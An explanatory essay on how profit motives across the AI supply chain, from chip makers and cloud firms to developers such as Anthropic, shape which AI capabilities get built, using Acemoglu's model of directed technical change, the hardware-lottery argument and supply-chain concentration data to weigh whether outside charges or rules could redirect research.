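# How market incentives direct AI capability development, and whether outside governance can correct them

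## The AI supply chain, and the difference between speed, direction and permission

Private companies build most of today's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they need revenue, investors and a lead over their rivals to keep going. Those needs influence which abilities the companies pay to develop, and therefore what AI systems can do. The AI supply chain runs from chip makers, through data centres and the developers who train AI models, to the sellers and users of AI products.

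In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". They extracted links among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and the network looks more like a web than a chain. For example, a cloud company that rents out computers may also train its own models and sell finished applications. Following a single path through the web is still the easiest way to see how it works.

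This section traces the supply chain for one AI capability, the ability to write software. A coding agent is a program built around an AI model. When a programmer asks it to fix a fault or add a feature, it reads the existing code, writes changes, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), sells a popular coding agent called Claude Code. Its suppliers and customers are unusually easy to trace because it published detailed accounts in October 2026 in order to sell shares to the public.

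### From the chip to the customer

A model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means doing an enormous amount of arithmetic at once. NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom design chips that do this faster than ordinary processors, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names NVIDIA as the leader. NVIDIA's managers decide what each new generation of its chips will do well, and data-centre owners buy most of the chips. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from its data-centre business.

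NVIDIA's gross margin for that quarter was 74.8%, so about $25 of every $100 in sales covered the direct cost of the products. This suggests a large markup, which is the amount by which a product's price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. Gross margin is only a rough guide to markup because it uses the average cost of all units, and the next chip may cost more or less than that. Either way, NVIDIA wants many buyers for each new generation at close to the present price.

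NVIDIA pays other firms to make its chips. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, and *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) lists the Dutch company ASML as their only maker. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. AI processors have to exchange data with their memory very quickly, so manufacturers stack several memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the last step, which joins processor and memory into one working unit.

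TSMC decides how many factories to build and wants enough orders to keep them full. Its chairman said that nearly all AI firms work with the company and that customers keep raising their orders even as it expands, according to Zheng (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. It has no particular stake in coding agents, because a wafer brings in the same money whether the finished chips run a programmer's assistant or a companion chatbot.

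The chips then go to data centres. A handful of American cloud companies buy most of the advanced ones and rent some of them to developers, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Developers use this computing power, called compute, to train and run models. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with more from SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also each invested in Anthropic, and they buy its models and compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Each wants steady rent and a return on its stake, but also enough machines for its own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs".

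The developer uses the rented machines to build a model's capabilities. Researchers first train the model to predict vast amounts of text and code. They then have it practise particular tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed, which for a coding agent might mean changes to a program that pass its tests. Data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor sell some of the material for this training. Anthropic's staff choose the tasks and how much compute each line of research gets. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on computing to serve its customers.

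Anthropic's goals are harder to state than TSMC's because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things they must balance: the shareholders' money, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's main infrastructure contracts at $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that sum, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Other counts range from about $475 billion to $800 billion, depending on what they include. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The legal duty leaves Anthropic room to turn down a profitable product, but with these contracts to pay for, turning down many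 would be expensive.

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay according to how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model processes. Kahn points out that many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Managers who buy coding agents want more software for less money, and part of the saving may come from wages. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, reported that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, and attributed the growth mainly to business adoption and Claude Code. Growth slowed in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be nearing saturation, though it may equally pick up again.

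Firms in this chain try things, then invest again in the ones that make money. Gertz and Kilcrease write that the success of Claude Code apparently surprised Anthropic, just as ChatGPT's had surprised OpenAI, which suggests that AI's skill at programming was not simply planned because it would pay. OpenAI's video app Sora was a viral hit at first but failed because it cost more to run than it earned. Once a capability sells, its revenue pays for more compute, which brings more orders to data centres and, through them, to NVIDIA and TSMC.

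A coding agent affects some people who take no part in any of these payments. Patients bear part of the loss if it writes a security hole into a clinic's booking system, and thousands of strangers gain if it repairs a free software library. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are missing from its price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with harmful externalities, gives the example of firms that gain from automated decisions while the harm falls on the groups those decisions discriminate against. The paper also stresses that many of these costs are hard to measure. Nobody can predict with much confidence which of a model's capabilities people will misuse.

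### Three questions that debates tend to mix

Arguments about AI often mix up three questions: how fast it improves, which capabilities receive the research effort, and whether anyone should build or release a given capability, and for whom. The first two are usually called speed and direction. The third is the question of admissibility or, more loosely, permission.

Speed and direction can vary separately. If every developer worked at half its present pace, the world would get much the same mix of abilities, only later. A developer could also keep its pace and move half its researchers from coding agents to tools for finding drugs. But a choice about one often alters the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its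 rivals without this capability. Assigning researchers to it is a decision about direction that also increases speed. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, so its speed depends on its rivals too.

Permission is the easiest of the three to overlook, because passing a safety test can seem to settle it. OpenAI reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026, according to Gertz and Kilcrease, who think erotica could become a very lucrative consumer market. Suppose the company had gone ahead and the product had passed every test, turning away minors, refusing illegal material and keeping conversations private. Speed would hardly matter, since erotic chat does not need a better model than the ones already on sale. Direction would matter a little at first, and more if the product earned enough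 to draw in researchers. But people would still disagree about whether a company should sell sexual conversation with a machine to millions of adults. Some would call it the adults' own business, while others would worry about what it does to lonely people or to how people treat one another. No test result could settle that disagreement, because the critics would object even to a product that worked as intended.

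In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security flaws for which no fix yet exists, and that it would withhold the model from public release. This capability is closely related to the coding agent's, since reading code well enough to repair it is similar to reading it well enough to break in. Anthropic decided not to permit use by the general public, but that decision covered only the model's release, after the capability had already been developed.

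A refusal of this kind also works only until somebody else releases something similar. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) that anyone can download, run and modify. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that a freely available open-weight model tends to match a leading closed one within a few months, and that anyone with enough technical skill can strip out its safeguards. If an open-weight model turns out badly, the company that released it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, whereas it could shut down an online service.

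A firm that sees this coming may decide that by holding back it would lose sales and protect nobody. If its competitors think the same way, they enter a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals might lower theirs. There can also be a race to the top, in which customers, staff or the public reward higher standards and rivals copy them. This is plausible for coding agents, because businesses buy most of them, and Gertz and Kilcrease expect business and government buyers to be more cautious than consumers. But these buyers reward security and reliability, as when a bank refuses to give its code to an agent that leaks it. They could push a whole industry to build excellent safeguards into a product that many other people think should never have been sold.

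### Why commerce matters more here than it did for nuclear technology

Nuclear technology reached the market by a different route. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, European academics supplied the first ideas, and the US government then ran the Manhattan Project to build a bomb during the Second World War. Private companies entered about a decade later, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them to run civilian power plants. By then officials had some idea of the technology's capabilities and dangers, and firms entered on terms set by law.

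With AI, companies lead at the early stage, while people are still discovering what the systems can do and what can go wrong. Market forces therefore affect the research as well as later sales. Government buys AI and restricts exports of advanced chips, but Gertz and Kilcrease note that each firm decides what safeguards to build into its models.

State control gave the nuclear programme a known decision-maker and, later, a legislature that had to vote before companies could take part. It did not guarantee a good direction, since the first thing the programme made was a weapon. The AI supply chain has no equivalent decision-maker, and the commercial pressure on its members has grown. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "no current plans to make revenue". By April 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

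Each firm in the coding agent's supply chain has a different question to answer. NVIDIA and TSMC need to know whether the orders will come, and the cloud company needs to know whether its tenant can pay. The developer asks whether the product will sell and then whether it is safe enough to sell, often using a written policy on dangerous capabilities to help answer the second question. All of them can answer carefully and honestly, and a new capability can still reach the market without anyone having asked whether it should exist. A developer may choose to ask, and Anthropic's charter gives its directors grounds to do so, but the sale does not depend on it. The problem is whether anyone outside these companies can make them ask, or can decide for them.

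## Why profit can steer innovation away from what society would choose

Anyone who wants to overrule an AI company's choice of what to build needs a way to tell when that choice is wrong. Many people usually want a product that earns a lot, and other people's worries about it do little to prove that the company chose wrongly. Economists study this problem as directed technological change, asking why research goes into one kind of technology rather than another and whether a different split would leave people better off.

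Early in the twentieth century, advances by Fritz Haber, Carl Bosch and other chemists led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased harvests, and to the mass production of more powerful explosives. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this case in *Distorted Innovation* (2023), a lecture to the American Economic Association, to show that two technologies can grow from the same science and differ enormously in their value to society. He thinks private firms are better than governments at trying out new methods, but that profit can misdirect their innovation in ways an outsider can measure.

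### A model with two technologies

Acemoglu imagines an economy with two ways of meeting a need, such as clean and dirty energy, or preventing a disease and curing it. A fixed number of scientists, S, divide themselves between the two:

S₁ + S₂ = S

A scientist who invents a new machine owns it and earns a profit on each one sold. Competitors can copy the machine, but less efficiently, and this limits the price. The profit from one invention is

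π = μ × ψ × x

where ψ is the cost of making one more machine, μ is the markup as a fraction of that cost, and x is the number sold. If a machine costs 100 to make and sells for 150, the markup is 0.5, and selling a thousand of them brings in 50,000. Scientists go wherever they expect to earn most.

A bigger market raises x and so attracts research. Acemoglu cites his earlier work with Joshua Linn on medicines, which found that a 1% larger market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The price of other inputs matters too. For example, expensive petrol makes petrol cars harder to sell and so less profitable to improve.

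Scarcity sometimes has the opposite effect. After the Dust Bowl ruined soil across the American Midwest in the 1930s, agricultural research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. In the model, both patterns depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one technology's inputs with the other's. When σ is above 1, research goes to the technology with the bigger market, but when it is below 1, people cannot easily do without the scarce product, so its price rises enough to attract research.

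A higher markup usually attracts research too, although the higher price reduces sales. Acemoglu knew of only one paper with evidence of this, a study of cancer research by Budish, Roin and Williams. It found that research leaned strongly towards treatments for late-stage cancer, which are more lucrative than early treatment or prevention because American patents last for a fixed term.

The last ingredient is past research. N stands for how far a technology has advanced, and δ for how much its own history helps the next discovery. If δ is zero, earlier work in either field helps both equally. If it is above zero, scientists are more productive in the field that is already ahead. Economists call this path dependence. Scientists work on both technologies only when the two offer the same reward:

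η₁ × N₁^δ × π₁ = η₂ × N₂^δ × π₂

Here η is the basic productivity of a scientist in each field. The equation multiplies how easy it is to invent something by how much the invention earns. If the left side is larger, scientists move to the first technology.

Progress in a field makes its product cheaper, so the next invention earns less, but it also adds knowledge that makes that invention easier. If δ is smaller than 1/σ, the price effect is stronger and research settles into a stable mix of the two technologies. If δ is larger, almost any starting point leads to an economy in which only one of them advances.

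### When the market's mix is the wrong one

Acemoglu compares this outcome with the choice of an imaginary planner who can assign scientists to fields but cannot change prices or break up monopolies. The planner counts everyone's income and also the harm that falls on outsiders. If n is the level of technology 2 divided by that of technology 1, his result rearranges to

n(best) ÷ n(market) = [(m₁ ÷ m₂) × (1 − τ₂) ÷ (1 − τ₁)]^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

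In this formula, m is the share of the price above cost, which equals μ ÷ (1 + μ). τ is the harm to outsiders as a fraction of what the technology adds to output, and it is negative if outsiders benefit. A result below 1 means the market has too much of technology 2.

The market gets the mix right when the part in square brackets equals 1. This happens if the two technologies have the same markups and the same effects on outsiders, or if the differences cancel out. Equally high markups everywhere would not misdirect research, though they could do other damage. NVIDIA's large margin, for instance, would matter for direction only if chips suited to some kinds of AI earned higher margins than chips suited to others. The exponent enlarges any difference because easy substitution and path dependence make scientists respond more strongly to it.

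Acemoglu describes five distortions, including externalities and markups. His main example of an externality is carbon emissions. Ditta, reporting on a conversation with him at the Harvard Kennedy School, adds an example closer to AI. Social media companies invest in keeping children engaged because the companies earn the advertising money, while the harm to wellbeing falls on the children.

The third reason is fashion among researchers. Acemoglu observes that many people in AI most admire systems that match human performance at a task, which gives them a reason to work on replacing people even where a tool to help people would be worth more. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, a later talk at the World Bank, Acemoglu (2026) connects this preference to Alan Turing's idea of how minds and computers work, and thinks science fiction has strengthened it. Company culture can have a similar effect. An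 article from the MIT Sloan School of Management describes an earlier argument by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that powerful firms such as Tesla create an environment that rewards automation and ignores the alternatives.

The fourth distortion is inequality. Two technologies may add the same amount to total income while one gives most of it to people who are already rich. A society may care about that, but an inventor's profit does not depend on it. The fifth is coordination failure, as when everyone stays with an inferior technology because everyone else uses it. Firms may also explore too few alternatives and have none ready when conditions change.

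Acemoglu quantifies only externalities and markups. Researchers can at least try to measure those two, and a government that corrects them does not need to know more about technology than the companies do. It is much harder to show that an untried idea would have worked better, or that excitement about a popular one is only a fad.

### The smallest charge that changes the choice

Suppose a company must choose each year between two lines of research. Path A earns it 10 and harms other people by 5. Path B earns it 8 and benefits other people by 1. The company picks A because it earns more. Counting everyone, A is worth 5 and B is worth 9, so society would be better off by 4 with B.

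A charge of 2 on path A would leave the company indifferent between the two paths, and anything higher would make it choose B. The charge can be well below the harm of 5 because it only has to close the gap in profit. The regulator also doesn't need to know the exact harm, since B is the better path whenever A's harm is greater than 1. In practice, one charge has to cover many companies with different profit gaps, so economists usually recommend setting it at the full harm. Companies that gain enough from A to pay for the damage can then still choose it.

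Now suppose research accumulates. Each year of work on a path adds 1 to its yearly earnings from then on, while the neglected path's earnings stay the same.

| Years already spent on A | A earns | B earns | Charge needed to switch | A's value to everyone | B's value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | just over 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | just over 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | just over 7 | 10 | 9 |

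If the government imposes the charge at once, it can lower the charge each year as B improves and end it after the third year. If it waits three years, the charge has to start more than twice as high and last six years. If it waits five years, A has become the better path even for society, so there is no longer a reason to switch. This last result assumes that A's harm stays at 5. If the harm grew with the technology, as it does in Acemoglu's model, and stayed at half of A's earnings, A would be worth only 7.5 to society in the fifth year and switching would still make sense.

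Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, reach a similar conclusion with a full model of economic growth. They find that temporary taxes and subsidies can permanently shift innovation to clean technology if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, and that delay leads to a longer period of slow growth later. Their best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies rather than relying on the tax alone. According to the survey *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), older climate models treated technological progress as given and recommended a tax that rises over time. The survey concludes that allowing for innovation can change this advice profoundly.

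### Automation, medicine and cars

To find out how large the distortions are, Acemoglu reanalyzed data from three earlier studies. In each, he looked for something that made one kind of research more profitable, measured how much research shifted in response, and used that response to estimate σ and δ. He then added separate estimates of harms and markups. The table shows his main results from data in five-year intervals.

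| | Automation | Health care | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Patents in 66 countries, 1986–2015 | Medical articles on 279 diseases in 193 countries, 1990–2019 | Patents of 3,412 firms in 58 countries, 1986–2005 |
| What shifted research | An ageing workforce | The burden of each disease | Fuel prices |
| Technology the market overdoes | Automation | Cures, compared with prevention | Dirty engines, compared with clean ones |
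| Estimated σ and δ | 1.69 and 0.23 | 1.10 and 0.07 | 2.73 and 0.19 |
| Best ratio, as a share of the market's | 82% | 43% | 44% |
| Loss from the wrong mix | About 1% of consumption | About 6% of health-care consumption | About 3% of consumption |

The automation study, originally by Acemoglu and Restrepo, uses differences in how fast countries age. Machines that replace manual workers become more valuable where there are fewer people of the age that does most manual work. In the long run, 1% more ageing went with a shift of 1.14% towards automation patents. To estimate the harm, Acemoglu assumed that workers who lose a job take a pay cut of about 15%, which their former employer has no reason to count. Combined with evidence on how many jobs robots displace, this gives a harm of 7%, which the exponent in his formula turns into an 18% gap between the market's mix and the best one. If only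 half the workforce would suffer such pay cuts, the gap is 9% and the loss falls to 0.2% of consumption.

The health-care result comes mostly from markups. Acemoglu estimates that the markup over the cost of making one more unit is about 63% of the price for curative products and about 32% for preventive ones. He also compared 71 new medical technologies and found that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cures. Using that comparison in place of markups gives a best ratio of 58% and a loss of 18%. The estimate of σ is the weakest part of the analysis. No detailed data separate preventive from curative research, so he measured how research moves between diseases and applied the result to the choice between prevention and cure, where research may respond quite differently.

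The evidence on cars is the most convincing because the original study compares individual firms. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) collected inventions that firms had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, since patenting in all three suggests that an invention is valuable. They classed combustion engines as dirty and electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and firms sell their cars in different markets. General Motors depends more on American buyers and Toyota more on Japanese ones, so a tax change in one country affects the two companies differently. These differences let the researchers separate the effect of fuel prices from other changes in the world economy.

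Aghion and colleagues found that firms facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also found path dependence, both within firms and between them. Firms that had produced dirty inventions tended to produce more of them, and the same held for clean inventions. A firm was also more likely to invent clean technology if its inventors lived in countries where other firms were doing so.

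Acemoglu's estimate of the harm from dirty cars depends heavily on whose losses he counts. He starts from a worldwide cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide. His main result counts only the American share, about $26, and puts the best ratio at 44%, which is a moderate correction. If he counts the damage to everyone, using the same patents and model, the ratio falls to almost zero, meaning that the planner would practically stop research on dirty engines.

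### The case against steering

In *How Many Light Bulbs Does It Take to Change the World?* (2019), the British science writer Matt Ridley argues that nobody can direct innovation because nobody can predict it. He notes that 21 people can claim to have invented the light bulb more or less independently, yet nobody foresaw it. He adds that hardly anyone in the 1980s wished for a search engine, and that if Google's founders had never met, one of their rivals would have built something similar. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that the knowledge a society needs is scattered among ordinary people, where no central planner can collect it.

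On this view, a government that picks a technology risks public money on poor information. Ridley notes that official attempts to champion new technologies have a long record of failure. Supporters of state direction often cite the internet and GPS. According to a review of his later book by AIER (the American Institute for Economic Research), Ridley answers that such inventions were either mostly private or so close to ready that they would have appeared anyway. A review at Econlib, an economics website, reports his more general argument that people who want someone in charge are likely to lose at least as many opportunities as they gain.

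Acemoglu concedes much of this. He cites research finding that the US Defense Department's traditional research contracts have become less effective than open-ended ones, and that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make firms more productive. He also mentions successes, such as South Korea's support for heavy and chemical industries, but these involved broad sectors rather than particular inventions.

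*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research group, applies the idea of a "so-so" technology to AI. Such a technology replaces workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. The paper argues that an official trying to identify one in advance would have to predict whether workers will use it as an aid or lose their tasks to it, how much it will raise the firm's productivity, and whether new jobs will appear at the firm's suppliers and customers. Even measuring productivity afterward is difficult.

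The official would also have to guess what later inventions the technology might make possible. The laser's inventor called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, and lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and perform surgery. The group's best example is the automatic telephone switch, which AT&T introduced when operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Many operators lost their jobs, and those who found others often earned less. But later groups of young women did not suffer lasting harm, and the switches led to today's digital networks. Stopping the switches to protect the operators would have been a serious mistake, even though the official would have had good evidence of harm.

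In the numerical example, this amounts to giving path A a later benefit of 5 that nobody could have foreseen. A is then worth 10 to everyone and B is worth 9, so the charge makes people worse off. The group adds that a few large AI companies know far more about the technology than any regulator and could shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, doubts the diagnosis itself. He argues that adopting AI is so disruptive that firms only do it where the gain is large, which would make "so-so" uses less common than Acemoglu fears.

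These are strong reasons for a government not to choose inventions, but weaker reasons not to impose a charge on measurable harm. A fuel tax does not require anyone to decide whether electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars will win, and Aghion and colleagues found that higher fuel prices redirected research anyway. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can direct innovation, unless directing it means naming the exact invention. Ridley's argument is also in tension with itself. If inventions arrive once the time is ripe, whoever is working on them, then steering research away from one should mostly delay it. Stephen Davies, who wrote a commentary in the same volume, avoids this difficulty by rejecting the idea of ripeness. He points to earlier civilisations whose inventive periods ended, partly because of rules meant to protect people from change. If he is right, steering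 is more dangerous than Ridley's theory implies.

The Economic Innovation Group prefers letting AI develop and then helping the workers it displaces. This approach works best for losses that money can make up for later, such as a period of lower wages, and would do less for a patient whose medical records have been stolen.

### How much carries over to AI

The general finding that research follows profit applies to AI better than the numerical estimates from other industries do. Research has followed profit in cars, medicines and crops. When the Civil War cut the supply of American cotton to Victorian mills, the industry produced a burst of new machinery for spinning Indian varieties. AI developers also depend on revenue, so their research probably follows profit too. A study of American air conditioners and water heaters by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins suggests that innovation can change direction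 without slowing down. Higher energy prices made the products more efficient and had no significant effect on the overall amount of innovation.

Acemoglu does not estimate the size of σ or δ for AI, and his published abstract describes even the existing results as "suggestive evidence" based on rough estimates. The data track changes over five or ten years, and AI developers can go through several generations of models in that time. The data also come from patents and published articles, but an AI company may keep its most valuable methods secret.

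The idea of two separate paths also fits AI badly. A scientist in the model works on either clean or dirty engines, but one training run may improve an AI system's programming, grasp of biology and powers of persuasion together. The car study had a mild version of this problem with "grey" innovation. A more efficient petrol engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes petrol cars more attractive, so its effect on total emissions is unclear. Much of AI may be grey in this sense, including Mythos's skill at finding security flaws, which led Anthropic to withhold it.

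Path dependence could be stronger or weaker in AI than in cars. Revenue from a coding agent that sells well can pay for more computing power, and the agent can help write its successor's software, which would give the leading path a growing advantage. If σ were as high as it is for cars, a δ above 0.37 would push all research onto one path, compared with the 0.19 Acemoglu found. But skills from general training may transfer between fields so readily that a neglected path never falls far behind. Nobody has measured this, so the argument against delay rests on a plausible analogy with cars.

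Acemoglu has not quantified most of his reasons for thinking that AI has taken a wrong direction. In the World Bank talk he blames the dominance of a few large companies and an ideology that undervalues people. He also argues that technology firms make their money by selling software to big businesses, which suits tools for automating work, and that they lack the specialised knowledge to build good tools for, say, electricians. These explanations are reasonable, but they resemble the fads and coordination failures that his lecture set aside as too hard to verify. He also says that American tax policy, like that of other rich countries, favours spending on equipment over spending on workers. That problem is easier to act on, because the government created the bias and could remove it without deciding which kind of AI is better.

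Adjusting profits stops being a sensible remedy when a technology does almost as much harm as it adds to output. The best amount of further research is then close to none, as with dirty engines once the model includes worldwide damage. Ditta reports that Acemoglu draws a similar conclusion about social media. If the evidence continues to show serious harm to children, Acemoglu wants strict rules and enforcement, because a tax that reduces the harm only a little would not be enough.

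## How chips, data centres and investors favour some kinds of AI

In AI, equipment adds to the path dependence that Acemoglu describes. Chip makers design processors around the methods that already sell, which makes those methods cheaper to develop further. Few companies can afford enough equipment to compete, and those that buy it have to earn the money back.

### Methods that suit the chips

A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available computers, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) while working at Google. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. Training one takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, preferably many at once. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors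 then ran instructions one after another and could not train large networks. Some laboratories built special machines, but without a consumer market they could not pay for new versions. One maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after its initial military research funding ran out.

Graphics processors, or GPUs, were designed for video games. They do many simple calculations at the same time, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

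Hooker worries that newer chips will make it harder for the next unusual idea to get this far. She cites a 2019 estimate that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. It pays for itself only if people keep using it for more than three years, so designers build for the calculations that existing commercial products need. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, were meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They might have failed anyway, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know which ideas would have succeeded on different hardware.

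Developers now have more kinds of chip to choose from. The investment firm InterCapital counts three in Anthropic's supply contracts: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and NVIDIA's GPUs. This gives Anthropic some protection if one supplier raises its prices or runs short. The wider choice helps a researcher with an unusual method much less, because the makers are competing to run the same popular models. Capsule networks, for example, performed poorly on both TPUs and GPUs.

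*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to language models. Nearly all the leading ones are Transformers, a type of neural network that usually writes one token after another. Text diffusion models instead start with a rough version of the whole passage and refine it in several steps. The paper warns, based on argument rather than measurement, that chips optimised for Transformers could lead the industry to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. But it also notes that concentrating on a method that suits the hardware can speed up progress. A specialised chip could therefore make AI improve faster while narrowing the range of methods people try.

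Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would help to create a market for it. Hooker describes several ways of shrinking a neural network that worked well in theory but ran poorly on existing chips. By 2020, the first chips that supported one of them were on sale. In this case, many companies already wanted smaller networks. A university group with an untested idea usually can't promise a chip maker orders in return for a new feature, as a large developer can.

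Even if hardware narrows the choice of methods, which capabilities suffer is a separate question. A Transformer can learn to write software or to summarise medical records, and chips do not favour either task. Hooker points out that brains use very little energy and learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. If chips have steered research away from anything, it is plausibly systems with those two strengths, but this is speculation.

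### Who can afford to build

The costs of entry are clearer. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for a chip factory in 2017, and TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is about nine times that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for roughly the same three months was about half that sum, although it also has many other customers. Hooker mentions an American programme begun in 2018 that committed $1.5 billion of public money to microelectronics research, which is less than the four companies together spent on an average day that quarter.

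A developer without its own data centres can rent computers, but often from a competitor. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave for a cheaper supplier, and SpaceX can take the computers back to use for Grok.

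Cen and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated the whole supply chain is. They began with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of each one's deals, month by month from November 2022. They used a language model to process every page twice and extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. When they checked 50 of the records by hand, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and four came from sources they could not check. After removing rarely mentioned names and unclear records, they had 4,520 organisations with 37,472 ties between them.

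The table covers only ties between companies. To get the last column, the researchers squared each company's share of the ties, added up the squares and divided 1 by the total. Four companies with a quarter of the ties each would give 4, so a small number means a few companies dominate.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Share of ties held by the best-connected tenth | Number of equal companies that would be as concentrated |
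|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| All company ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties overall. But the search began with 36 companies that included all of the top fifteen, so the method partly produced this ranking. The study also counts ties rather than money. TSMC has 27 hardware ties to companies outside its own cluster and NVIDIA has 165, yet NVIDIA depends on TSMC to make its chips. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, which is not in the top ten. Cen and colleagues think market shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration than their figures do.

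They also conclude that concentration is rising, though this is less certain. The share held by the best-connected tenth has grown since late 2023, but so has the number of equal companies, which by their own definition points to less concentration. Both could rise if several companies are catching up with the leaders while many small ones enter with only a tie or two.

The evidence shows that few companies can train a frontier model, and that they depend on even fewer suppliers. It does not show what these companies will train their models to do. They could each try something different, or they could all pursue the same customers.

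### Why the money has to come back soon

Companies depreciate equipment, spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. Google told investors that servers and networking gear made up about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure, and that this equipment generally lasts six years. Its data centres last between seven and 40 years. On a six-year schedule, servers that cost $60 billion add $10 billion a year to expenses. If better chips made them uncompetitive after three years, the owner would have to recover $20 billion a year instead. Six years may be too long or too short an estimate, but either way the owner has to recover the cost of the servers well before that of the building.

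The spending has already used up much of the cash the cloud companies generate. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta combined. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Google had also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment and other supplies in future years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it might be more convenient to spread the expansion over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not last that long.

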